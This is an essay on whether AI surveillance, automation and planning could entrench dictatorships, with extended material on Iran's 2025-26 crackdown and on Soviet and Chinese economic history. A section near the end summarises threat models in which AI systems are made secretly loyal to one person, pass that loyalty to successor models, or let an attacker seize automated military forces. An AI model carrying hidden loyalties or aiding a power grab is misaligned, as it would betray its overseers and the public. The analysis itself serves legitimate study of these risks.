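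Peter Lorentzen makes a similar case for tolerating small protests. In his model in *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), protesting is risky, so only groups with serious grievances protest, and the government learns whom it needs to pay off. It would learn nothing if it crushed every protest, or if it made protest completely safe, because then everyone would protest. The model fits the thousands of Chinese protests over wages and housing, many of which ended in payments to the protesters. In *China's Strategic Censorship* (2014), Lorentzen argued that a regime can let journalists expose corrupt local officials, but will allow less of this as social tension rises, because the reports might then show people how many others are angry. The ruler would therefore have less information about local officials when he most needed it.

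These channels work best for grievances the government is willing to hear about. A worker can petition over unpaid wages, but nobody petitions to replace the leader. The ruler may therefore know a lot about wages, housing and pollution but very little about whether people want him gone.

### How one could tell who is right

Researchers could settle part of the disagreement by repeating Yang's experiment with a current language model. If the model caught as large a share of forbidden posts in a crisis as in calm times, and as large a share in heavily censored places as in freer ones, the data problem would no longer be much of an obstacle to censorship. The experiment would not show whether the ruler knew what people were holding back.

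If Chinese security reports from early November 2022 ever leak, they would be better evidence on that, because they would show whether anyone warned that the lockdowns could cause protests in many cities at once, and whether the warning reached Xi. If the reports described only vague dissatisfaction, Beijing's situation would resemble East Berlin's in 1989. Evidence that leaders ignored a specific forecast would instead support the view that surveillance works and the ruler is the weak point.

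The timing of concessions is a rougher test of how well informed a ruler is. A ruler who knows that people are close to revolt should make concessions before they take to the streets. In Henan, officials announced the first repayments to bank depositors the day after the large protest in July 2022, and the national government dropped most of its Covid rules less than two weeks after the White Paper protests. In both cases the government seems to have found out late. But the known cases make rulers look worse informed than they are, because well-timed concessions prevent the protests that would have drawn attention to them. A fair count would start with grievances, such as every bank failure or factory closure in a province, and record whether officials paid before or after people protested.

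Even very good information would leave some uprisings unpredictable. The first two societies in the table differ by one step in one person's threshold, and that person may not know it until a protest starts. A ruler who can't predict a revolt might still survive it if the police react quickly and obey. In Leipzig on 9 October the authorities had thousands of armed men in the city, but nobody in charge was willing to order them to shoot.

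## Whether machines could replace the people a dictator depends on

Every ruler depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. East Germany's leaders lost control of Leipzig because nobody would give the order to fire. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can deliberately lose files, and workers can strike. Officials, soldiers or police defect when they refuse to go on serving the ruler. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler would need the consent of far fewer people.

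### Coups and defections

Dictators have usually faced more danger from insiders than from crowds. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by irregular means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, or 68%, and popular uprisings removed 32. Many of these coups replaced the leader but left the regime in place, which is why coups account for only 35% of regime endings.

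The success of an uprising also depends on what the security forces do. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or expel an occupier. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They argue that this is partly because soldiers are more reluctant to fire on unarmed crowds. Campaigns did much better when soldiers changed sides, but soldiers also tend to abandon regimes that are already losing, so defection can be a result of defeat as well as a cause.

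Street cameras do little to stop a coup. Generals have legitimate reasons to meet, they know what the police monitor, and some of them command the police. Naunihal Singh found in *Seizing Power* (2014) that coup attempts by senior commanders succeeded about twice as often as attempts by the lowest ranks. Sometimes the plotter is in charge of surveillance, as in 1979, when the director of South Korea's intelligence agency shot President Park Chung-hee dead at dinner.

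Software could help a ruler more if it monitored insiders. Suppose ten of a country's 10,000 senior officers are plotting. The 99% accurate test that produced a thousand false positives for every real threat in the general population would flag about ten plotters and 100 loyal officers. About one flagged officer in eleven would be guilty, a high enough share to justify tapping all their phones. Dismissing them all would weaken the military, as Stalin found when Germany invaded in 1941, a few years after he had purged much of his officer corps. The ruler would also have to trust whoever reads the alerts.

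The older protection against coups is a second armed force to check the first, such as Iran's Revolutionary Guards alongside its regular army. Erica De Bruin, in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), finds that such counterweights make coups less likely to succeed, but that creating a new one can provoke officers into attempting a coup.

### Iran from 2022 to 2026

In September 2022 protests spread across Iran after a young woman, Mahsa Amini, died in the custody of the morality police, who had arrested her over her headscarf. The government responded with force and later with technology. According to the Irish Examiner's *Iran electronically scans women for headscarf violations, UN report warns*, UN investigators found that officials were flying drones over public places to look for uncovered women and had installed facial recognition at the gate of a Tehran university. The police also offered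 an app, Nazer, that let people report uncovered women in vehicles.

The technology was better at identifying women without headscarves than at getting them to wear one. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it was already failing to stop the disobedience before 2026. The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2026) shows that people still did much of the enforcement. Officials closed at least 50 cafés, restaurants and other businesses between June and October 2025 for serving women without headscarves. That October, an official in Tehran announced that squads of 80,000 trained volunteers would monitor women in public, which suggests that the cameras were not working as intended.

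A much larger uprising began on 28 December 2025 with protests over the economy, which spread to all 31 provinces and turned into demands for fundamental change. On the evening of 8 January, as millions of people took to the streets, the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day Iran's National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint". Witnesses told the UN investigators that the forces fired into crowds with shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns. The shutdown hid the killing and made it harder for protesters to coordinate, but the government also lost information it could have collected from people's phones.

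Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The government announced 3,117 deaths on 21 January. A day later, Iran Human Rights reported at least 3,428 documented killings and warned that the real number was much higher (*Iran Protests Death Toll*, 2026). According to The Times of Israel's *UN rights body condemns Iran’s ‘brutal repression’ of protests, mandates probe* (2026), an Iranian official told Reuters that at least 5,000 people had died, including 500 members of the security forces. By March the UN Human Rights Council's investigators were citing a rights group's estimate of over 7,000 deaths, including more than 230 children. Anastasopoulos and Lian say the toll may have passed 30,000. That is possible, because Iran has refused to let the UN investigators in, but the documented cases support a figure of about 7,000.

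The arrests went on for months. One rights group put the total at more than 50,000 by mid-February. In September, Iran's police chief put it at only 6,000 (The Express Tribune, *Iran police chief says 6,000 people arrested so far over January protests*, 2026). His figure can't include everyone arrested, because the judiciary had already referred 10,538 people for prosecution by 17 February. The judiciary announced three more hangings on 8 November, and a rights group says courts have sentenced at least 121 people to death over the protests (Rad, *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount*, 2026).

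The regime has also outlived its leader. US and Israeli airstrikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him. Perry (2026), in *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession*, cites Israeli officials who say Mojtaba is badly wounded and has not appeared in public. Former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures think the Revolutionary Guards may now dominate key decisions. Some of these sources are from a country at war with Iran, so their account may be unreliable. If it is right, a force that helped put down the uprising now has power over the leader it was supposed to protect.

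### The last-mile problem

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats new powers of surveillance, but they still rely on coercion carried out by people who can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The government did need large numbers of armed men, but enough of them obeyed. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that foreign Shia militias also took part. The government may have used them because it doubted some of its own troops, since foreign fighters are less likely to have relatives in the crowd, or it may have wanted more men.

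In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people who carry out their orders are willing to be. Autocracies run with AI, he argues, would have no such limit. His example is a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main fear is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could use such a force without anyone else's cooperation.

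The fewer people who must obey an order, the less likely it is that any of them will refuse. Suppose a crackdown needs twenty commanders, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty obey is 36%. If machines replaced fifteen of them, the chance that the remaining five all obey would be 77%, and with a single commander it would be 95%. Real refusals are not independent, because an officer who sees a colleague refuse may do the same. In a smaller group, fewer colleagues could set that example.

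Automation has gone furthest in the tasks that need no physical force.

| Task | Who does it now |
|---|---|
| Recognising a face or a forbidden message | Software, with people checking some of the results |
| Blocking a post, a train ticket or a phone | Software, often after an official puts someone on a list |
| Making arrests, searching homes and guarding prisons | People |
| Choosing whom to shoot and firing | Mostly people, some of them using remote-controlled weapons |

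Blocking can do serious harm by itself. In June 2025, during and after a war with Israel, Iran deactivated the SIM cards of journalists and human rights defenders, apparently for criticising the government online. It could do this without sending officers to visit them or getting a court's approval. The UN Human Rights Council's investigators found that the deactivations also cut people off from banking and other essential services. To have their SIM cards reactivated, they had to delete posts, publish pro-government content, or both.

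But blocking phones does not clear a crowded square. Drones are the machines most likely to do that first, though Amodei notes that those used in the war in Ukraine were not yet fully autonomous. Killing from the air is easier to automate than ordinary policing, which involves searching flats, questioning neighbours and moving prisoners who resist. A ruler might therefore be able to use machines to massacre people well before machines could do ordinary police work.

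Cost may not be much of an obstacle in the long run. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 once factories mass-produce them. At $18, a million robots working day and night would cost $158 billion a year, not far below the roughly $190 billion that China spent on internal security in 2019. At $1, they would cost $9 billion. No robot can yet do everything a police officer does, so these figures show only that cost would not hold a dictator back for long once one could.

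A ruler might not have to replace everyone. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup to succeed when they could keep other forces from intervening. A small automated force that guarded the palace, the broadcasters and the main barracks could protect a ruler in the same way. Human officers who expected it to win would also have less reason to defect.

Critics can argue that people will develop countermeasures, as they have against cameras. Amodei replies that defences against powerful AI will need comparably powerful AI, which ordinary citizens will not have. That seems right for drones, which are much harder to fool than cameras if they can see in the dark and don't need to identify anyone. A better objection is that men with rifles killed thousands of people in Iran in a few days, so human reluctance limits repression less than Amodei suggests. Automation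 would change the outcome mainly in cases like Leipzig, where the people in command were close to refusing.

### Rulers who don't need workers

Rulers also need people to produce what the state spends. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, gives the best-known account of how many people a ruler must satisfy, called selectorate theory. The selectorate, S, is everyone who could become part of the ruling group. The ruler needs the support of a certain number of them, who form the winning coalition, W.

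In a simplified version, the ruler has revenue R each year and pays each supporter z. A rival promises the defectors everything in the first year, which is R/W each. After that the rival will choose supporters afresh from the selectorate, so a defector has only a W/S chance of being paid in later years. If people value next year's income at a fraction d of this year's, they stay loyal when

z/(1 − d) ≥ R/W + (W/S) × dz/(1 − d).

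The ruler must therefore pay out at least a fraction (1 − d)/(1 − dW/S) of revenue. In the table, d is 0.9.

| Supporters the ruler needs (W) | People who could fill those places (S) | Share of revenue the ruler must pay out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 10 million | 10% |
| 10 | 20 | 18% |
| 10 | 11 | 55% |

A ruler can pay supporters less when they are easy to replace. If machines took over the work of all but ten of a ruler's 10,000 supporters, those ten would cost no more in total than the 10,000 had, as long as millions of people could do their jobs. If the ten were the engineers who kept the machines running, and only eleven people in the country knew how, they would cost over five times as much.

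The evidence for the theory is mixed. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues found that leaders with small coalitions stay in power longer. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone replied in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that many of the statistical results in Bueno de Mesquita's book disappear after a proper adjustment for how democratic each country is. The simple version above also assumes that supporters can't unite to demand more.

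Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. *Oil Wealth and Regime Survival in the Developing World* (Benjamin Smith, 2004) found that oil-rich regimes between 1960 and 1999 lasted longer and faced fewer protests and civil wars. But *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they did not generally become more authoritarian as their oil income grew.

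*Oil and Autocratic Regime Survival* (2015), by Wright, Frantz and Geddes, may explain part of the disagreement. They found that rising oil income helped dictatorships survive by protecting them from rival autocratic groups rather than from democratisation. Higher oil income was also associated with higher military spending, which suggests that rulers used the money to keep their officers loyal.

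Oil has thus helped rulers pay the people they depend on but has not let them do without those people. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil money, but in late 1978 striking oil workers stopped most of the country's exports, and he fled a few weeks later. AI could replace workers and soldiers as well as taxpayers, which oil could not. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to become much less effective for this reason.

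Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the economic side of this problem *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), after the "resource curse" of oil states. They argue that once AI does most of the work, governments and companies will earn their income from AI and lose their reason to invest in people. *Democracy Dies in Data Centers*, an essay on a Georgetown University site, makes a similar comparison. It adds that AI may replace office workers before manual workers and so weaken the middle class, which has often led demands for democracy. The essay has no data of its own on whether this is happening.

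*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to work, fight and take part. As AI takes over these roles one by one, people lose influence even if nobody plans it. The ruler could lose influence too, and might end up approving AI decisions that no human in the government understands.

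One reply is that governments already spend heavily on people who produce little, but differences in pensions fit the view that people with less leverage get less. Retired people in rich democracies receive large pensions, and they can vote. In China, where retired people can't vote the party out, retired farmers typically get a state pension of a few hundred yuan a month or less, while retired civil servants get several thousand. Past contributions explain part of the gap.

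A better reply is that generosity could become very cheap. Suppose a government spends 40% of national output on its people, and AI then raises output tenfold. The government could cut their share to 5% and they would still receive 25% more than before. A ruler would have good reason to pay this much to avoid trouble, as some Gulf monarchies do with oil money. But people would be less able to remove their government even though they were richer, so this reply doesn't address the fear of permanent dictatorship.

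*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* suggests that consumers could still put pressure on technology companies by boycotting them. That would work while people earn wages, but consumers whose whole income comes from the government have little to threaten the government with.

How much a dictator would still need people depends on how completely AI replaces human work. If people still had to do a tenth of the essential jobs, such as repairing power lines, those workers could stop everything else by striking. Amodei expects AI to adapt quickly to fill such gaps. He thinks people may keep physical jobs only a little longer, because AI will also speed up the development of robots.

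### Whoever controls the AI

A ruler who replaces soldiers and officials with AI still depends on the people who build, train and repair it. Forethought describes three ways those people or others could use the AI to seize power.

The first is for AI systems to be openly loyal to one person. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey his orders even when they are illegal. These robots would carry out an order to surround parliament that human soldiers might refuse.

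The head of an AI company might also tell the systems that had replaced its engineers to make the next model secretly loyal to him. That model would help to build its successors, which would inherit the loyalty, and years later the army might buy robots based on them. When Forethought published the report in April 2025, such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and engineers would probably have noticed someone trying it. Fewer engineers may be able to notice in future. Amodei wrote that by January 2026 AI was producing all or almost all of the code for some people, including engineers at Anthropic.

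The third danger is that a few people keep the best AI for themselves. They could use it to plan a coup, design weapons or break into the army's machines. If a whole army shares the same software, a single flaw in it might let an attacker take control of the entire army.

For an established dictator, these dangers offset some of the benefit of automation. Ending all coups, uprisings and insurgencies would raise the average dictatorship's median life from 14 years to 35. But if the machines that prevented them added a 1% risk each year that someone would take control of the machines, the median would be only about 23 years. Nobody knows how large this risk would be, since no government has yet had such a force. It could be highest during the changeover, when officers who expect machines to replace them are still armed.

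Forethought recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders audit it for secret loyalties. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person command enough of it to seize power. A dictator could adopt some of these measures, such as having two robot forces from rival developers check each other, as the Revolutionary Guards and the regular army do in Iran. A dictator would be less keen on machines that refuse illegal orders. Auditors would need to inspect everything, so they would be another group of people the dictator had to trust.

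Most dictators would also have to rely on foreigners for their AI. Amodei writes that, apart from China, most less democratic countries have no company that produces the most advanced models. They would have to get their AI from American or Chinese firms, or use models that others had published. A foreign supplier could withhold updates in a crisis or design the AI to be loyal to the supplier. Some of these governments could seize large data centres on their territory, along with the AI running there, but that would not enable them to build the next generation of models.

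## Why totalitarian economies stagnate and whether AI would change that

A dictator who wanted to develop advanced AI, rather than buy it from foreigners, would need an economy that can produce new technology. Totalitarian states have usually been bad at this. They have often grown quickly by adding workers and machines, but their productivity, or how much they produce with a given amount of labour and capital, has tended to grow slowly. Economists give three main reasons: planners don't know enough, managers gain little by doing better, and people with new ideas are afraid. AI could reduce all three problems, but probably not equally.

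### What planners don't know

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Ludwig von Mises argued that a state which owns every mine and factory cannot work out how to use them well. Because the state never sells these things, they have no market prices. Planners choosing between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine can list the steel, cement and labour each project needs, but without prices they can't add up the lists to see which costs less.

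In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that planners lack knowledge as well as a way to calculate. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without needing to know why. A planner would have to find out who uses tin, what for, and how easily each user could switch to something else. Much of the knowledge planners need is local and soon out of date, such as which machine is idle this week or which ship is sailing half empty. Hayek thought such knowledge could never reach them as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality.

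### Managers without incentives, inventors without protection

Better information would not help much if managers had no reason to act on it. One cause of this problem was what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called the soft budget constraint. Socialist states never closed factories that lost money, so managers paid little attention to prices and asked for as much material as they could get. This led to shortages throughout the economy, according to the economist Gérard Roland, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021).

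Rescuing a bad project can make sense once the money has been spent. Suppose a ministry has spent 100 million roubles on a factory that needs another 30 million to finish and will then be worth only 50 million. Finishing it gains the ministry 20 million, so it pays, even though the project as a whole loses 80 million. A manager who expects this has little reason to propose a better factory. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) compares the problem with other cases in which someone cannot commit to a policy in advance.

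Soviet managers also had a reason to hide what their factories could produce, because planners raised the target for anyone who exceeded it. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls this practice an almost universal feature of economic planning. *Ratchet Effect*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the bonus for meeting the target at 40% to 60% of a manager's monthly salary. Suppose a manager on 100 roubles a month gets 50 more for meeting the target and another 5 for beating it by 10%. If beating it all year raises the next year's target enough to make missing it 20 percentage points more likely, the manager gains 5 roubles a month this year and loses 10 a month, on average, the next. It is therefore safer to produce just over the target and hide any spare capacity.

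Fear does the most damage to new ideas because most of them fail. Suppose an engineer can spend 10 on an idea that has a one in five chance of earning 100. The expected gain is 10. If officials seize half of what successful inventors earn, the expected gain falls to zero. If they also punish each failure as sabotage, and the punishment is as bad for the engineer as losing another 5, the engineer can expect to lose 4.

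Stalin's police treated failure and disagreement as sabotage. They arrested the plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943 while the state promoted the false theories of his rival, Trofim Lysenko. They had also arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, who went on designing bombers in captivity. Fear evidently doesn't stop all technical work. Stalin knew he wanted bombers, and pilots could test whether they flew, but he had no test that simple for a theory of heredity.

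### Growth by investment alone

A state with these problems can still grow by building more factories. Growth accounting separates this kind of growth from improvements in productivity:

growth of output = productivity growth + a × growth of capital + (1 − a) × growth of labour.

The weight a, often about one-third, is the percentage by which output rises when capital alone rises by 1%.

Capital grows at sY/K − d, where s is the share of output invested, Y is yearly output, K is the stock of capital, and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. In the table, s is 30%, d is 5%, a is one-third, and neither labour nor productivity grows.

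| Capital as a multiple of yearly output | Growth of capital | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% |

Capital grows faster than output, so the ratio of capital to output rises and growth slows. In this example the ratio takes about 21 years to go from 2 to 4, while output rises by 41%. To keep capital growing at 10% when the ratio has reached 4, the state would have to invest 60% of output. It could force this for a while, leaving its people very little to live on, but only productivity growth can keep output rising indefinitely.

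### Why Soviet growth slowed

The Soviet economy broadly resembles this example. The productivity figures in the next table come from *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy* (Popov, 2006), and the output figures are rounded Western estimates, which are lower than the official Soviet ones.

| Decade | Growth of output per year | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 5–6% | 0.6% |
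| 1950s | 5–6% | 2.8% |
| 1960s | about 5% | lower than in the 1950s |
| 1970s | about 3% | lower than in the 1960s |
| 1980s | about 2% | below zero |

Soviet growth in the 1950s suggests that planning can raise productivity. Part of the growth was recovery from the war, but Popov finds that its pattern closely resembled that of Japan between the 1950s and 1970s, and of South Korea and Taiwan a little later. A planned economy can evidently grow quickly for a decade or two when it has peasants to move into factories and foreign technology to copy.

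Economists disagree about what went wrong afterwards. *The Soviet Economic Decline* (Easterly and Fischer, 1995) found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education. Between 1950 and 1987, the Soviet Union more than doubled the share of output it invested, but growth still fell. Japan and South Korea relied just as heavily on investment, but Easterly and Fischer think the Soviet Union suffered more because it was unusually bad at replacing workers with machines, so extra machines soon added little. Defence spending played a modest part.

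Easterly and Fischer find that productivity grew at a roughly constant rate until 1987, whereas Popov finds that its growth fell below zero. Both results can come from the same data. Suppose output grows by 2% a year, capital by 6% and labour by 1%. With a weight of 0.3 on capital and 0.7 on labour, the added capital and labour would account for growth of 2.5%, so productivity must have fallen by 0.5%. If machines are a poor replacement for workers, the weight on capital shrinks as capital accumulates. With a weight of 0.1 on capital and 0.9 on labour, the same inputs account for only 1.5%, so productivity rose by 0.5%. It is hard to tell from the data alone which weight is right. In *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, Beare also found an error in Easterly and Fischer's statistics, and correcting it changes their results substantially. They published a reply in 2008.

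The economic historian Robert Allen puts more of the blame on particular decisions. In *Farm to Factory* (2003), he argues that Soviet growth was impressive by the standards of poor countries until about 1970. By then the supply of spare farm labour had run out. Planners spent heavily on refitting old factories and on expensive Siberian oil and minerals, and the arms race took many of the best engineers away from civilian work. If Allen is right, wiser leaders might have avoided some of the slowdown. But one group of planners made these mistakes for the whole country, and no rival firm could profit by doing something else.

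Mark Harrison's explanation is the most relevant to surveillance. In *Coercion, Compliance, and the Collapse of the Soviet Command Economy* (2002), he models a ruler who decides how hard to coerce producers and producers who decide how hard to work. Heavy coercion can keep effort high for a long time, but effort drops if coercion becomes too costly or if people stop believing the threats. If he is right, cheap automated monitoring might have kept Soviet workers working hard, but it would have done less to improve their equipment.

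### What surveillance costs

Surveillance can also harm an economy. The Stasi's 91,000 full-time staff were about 1% of East Germany's workforce. Moving them all into productive jobs would have raised output once, by roughly 1%, so the loss of their labor can't explain why the country fell further behind West Germany year after year.

The damage to trust may have been more important. The Stasi recruited more informers in some parts of East Germany than in others, partly for administrative reasons. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) uses this variation to compare otherwise similar places on either side of internal borders. Where there had been more informers, people trusted each other and public institutions less after reunification. They also had lower incomes, were more likely to be unemployed and were less likely to be self-employed. An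 earlier version of the study, *The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (2015), also found fewer patents per person and larger population losses.

Self-employment and patents are useful measures because both involve risk and often require people to confide in partners or lenders. But the study measures outcomes in a market economy after the Stasi had gone, so it is evidence of lasting damage rather than of how much surveillance harmed East Germany's economy at the time.

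Cameras may do less of this damage than informers, because a street camera gives people no reason to suspect their colleagues. Software that reads private messages is more like an informer. Engineers might avoid discussing a failing project in writing if the police could visit them over a joke about their minister. No comparable study yet covers automated surveillance. The closest evidence is that Chinese firms produced more software after winning police contracts, but this concerns the companies that sold the technology, not the people living under it.

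### Growth under democracy and dictatorship

The case against planning applies most strongly to states that run the whole economy, which most dictatorships don't. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues compared democracies with autocracies more generally in *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), using data from 175 countries between 1960 and 2010. Countries often become democratic during an economic slump, so the growth that follows could simply be a recovery. After allowing for this, the study found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over 25 years.

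That gain is worthwhile, but it amounts to only 0.7 percentage points of growth a year. By official figures, China's income per person has risen more than twentyfold since 1978 without any move to democracy. Economic policy raised growth there far more than elections would have in the average country.

China's history supports the claim that totalitarian economies stagnate more than the claim that dictatorships in general do. In *Understanding China's Growth* (2012), Xiaodong Zhu estimated that productivity fell by about 1% a year between 1952 and 1978, mostly under Mao, and then rose by about 3% a year until 2007. The Communist Party ruled throughout, but in the second period it gave up much of its control over the economy by letting farmers sell their crops, allowing private firms and inviting foreign companies in.

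The political scientist Jennifer Lind thinks the party found a stable compromise, which she calls "smart authoritarianism". In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Rise of 'Smart Authoritarianism' in China*, she starts from Samuel Huntington's "king's dilemma", in which a ruler can have growth or political control but not both. She argues that China learned from Singapore how to get a good deal of each. It tolerates private companies, universities and some independent groups, but supervises them all. Lind accepts that this sacrifices some growth, and argues that Xi Jinping knows his policies harm the economy and considers the control worth the harm.

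The economic harm from political control can be hard to see. In November 2020 regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, an online finance company, less than two weeks after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Nobody can count the companies that other people then decided not to start. Lind is right that Chinese firms innovate, contrary to the old belief that they could only copy. But her smart authoritarian has to leave a lot alone, so her argument gives little reason to think that a ruler could control everything and still have an innovative economy.

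### What China's figures are worth

China's growth has slowed as the country has become richer. *China's Productivity Slowdown and Future Growth Potential* (2020), a World Bank study by Brandt, Litwack and colleagues, estimated that productivity grew 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis and 0.7% a year from 2009 to 2018. In the first nine months of 2026, output was 4.6% higher than a year earlier. Li (2026) reported in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that this was within the government's target of about 4.5% to 5%.

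The growth was uneven. High-tech manufacturing grew by 14.3% and industrial robot production by 29.1%, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). But fixed investment fell by 7.2% and private investment by 10.4%, according to 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). The property crash explains only part of the decline, since private investment outside property still fell by 6.7%.

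It isn't obvious what made up for the lost investment. A fall of that size would take about two and a half percentage points off growth if investment counted fully towards GDP. Retail sales of goods and services rose by only 2.6%. Exports rose by 16.4%, but imports rose faster, so the trade surplus in goods grew by just 0.2% of GDP. This mismatch is a reason to be careful with the growth figure, but it doesn't prove the figure is false. The investment figures include land purchases, which GDP leaves out, and past investment figures may have been too high.

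Luis Martínez gave a more general reason to doubt autocracies' growth figures in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022). He compared countries' reported growth with satellite measurements of how much light they gave off at night. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies. He concluded that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by as much as 35%. We can't use the comparison to work out how much a particular country exaggerated in a given year.

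An exaggeration of that size would distort estimates of productivity growth proportionally more than estimates of output growth. Suppose China invests 40% of its output, has capital worth four times its yearly output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Its capital then grows by 5% a year. If capital has a weight of 0.4 and the number of workers is steady, this adds 2 percentage points to output growth. If output really grows by 4.6%, productivity grows by 2.6%. If 4.6% overstates the true rate by 35%, output grows by 3.4% and productivity by only 1.4%. Exaggerated growth figures would also lead studies like Acemoglu's to understate the advantage of democracy.

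### Whether AI could do the planning

Since the first computers, people have hoped that machines could run a planned economy. In 1962 the Soviet scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a nationwide computer network to do this. The government never built it, partly because it would have cost over a trillion dollars in today's money, according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*. In 2016 Jack Ma predicted that data would make the planned economy "increasingly big". Four years later, the Chinese government cracked down on his company.

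The calculation is no longer the main difficulty. Planners can describe an economy with the equation x = Ax + d, where x is how much of each product must be made, A is a table of how much of each product goes into making every other, and d is what consumers and the state want. Suppose a tonne of steel takes half a tonne of coal, and a tonne of coal takes 0.2 tonnes of steel. To have 90 tonnes of steel for other uses, the country must make 100 tonnes of steel and 50 tonnes of coal. A computer can solve the same problem for a vast number of products.

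The answer is only as accurate as the figures in the table. If a tonne of steel actually takes 0.6 tonnes of coal, the planned 50 tonnes of coal are enough for only 83 tonnes of steel. The mines use 10 tonnes of that steel, which leaves 73 instead of 90. Factory managers who want a larger coal allowance have an incentive to misreport how much coal they need per tonne. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which favours planning, treats computation as a solved problem and suggests using machine learning to forecast demand where people's habits change slowly. Such forecasts would help more with bread than with new medicines.

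Simulations can easily be biased in the planner's favor. In Fernández Salguero (2026), *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, a computer planner beat simulated markets in every trial. The average welfare loss was about 0.10 under the planner and 0.27 under the better of two markets. But the planner could use the production table and the market firms could not, and in a typical run of the market version, 41% of industries had no firms. Fernández Salguero points out these flaws and does not claim to have shown that planning works better.

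Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, make the best case that AI has weakened Hayek's argument. They point out that AI can turn a worker's unspoken know-how into data that headquarters can copy, and can process far more of it than any human manager. Their model compares an organisation in which headquarters owns everything with one in which local managers own their branches. Let m be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's effort, and b the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could achieve alone. With N branches, of which headquarters can keep track of K, central ownership is certain to be better if

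m > (N/K) × (1 + b(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 branches and b = 0.2, coordination must multiply value by 2.4 if headquarters can follow only half of the branches, but by only 1.2 if AI lets it follow all of them.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find some support in American retailing. In 1987 Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite, and central staff came to decide what each shop would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is good evidence that computers can help large organisations grow, but much weaker evidence that they can plan a country's economy, because Walmart buys its goods in markets and can look up their prices. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, argues that planning inside a firm works only because markets outside it produce prices. The Soviet bloc had a similar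 advantage, since its members based the prices they charged each other on world market prices, but a world government that abolished markets would have no outside prices to copy.

AI could also spread decisions out. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb notes that headquarters also has know-how, for instance in marketing or supply chains. If AI made that available to everyone, the owner of a single restaurant could forecast demand as well as a chain does. A totalitarian state could, however, forbid people to use AI in this way. Goldfarb is also sceptical of drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a firm, which seems fair.

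It isn't safe to assume, as many critics do, that some knowledge will always be out of AI's reach. People once said the same about driving, and cars now drive themselves. As an example of such knowledge, Cosmos Institute describes a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something but couldn't say how she knows. In July 2026 even an AI company, Thinking Machines, cited Hayek to argue that a central intelligence can't gather what workers know (quoted in DBx 2026).

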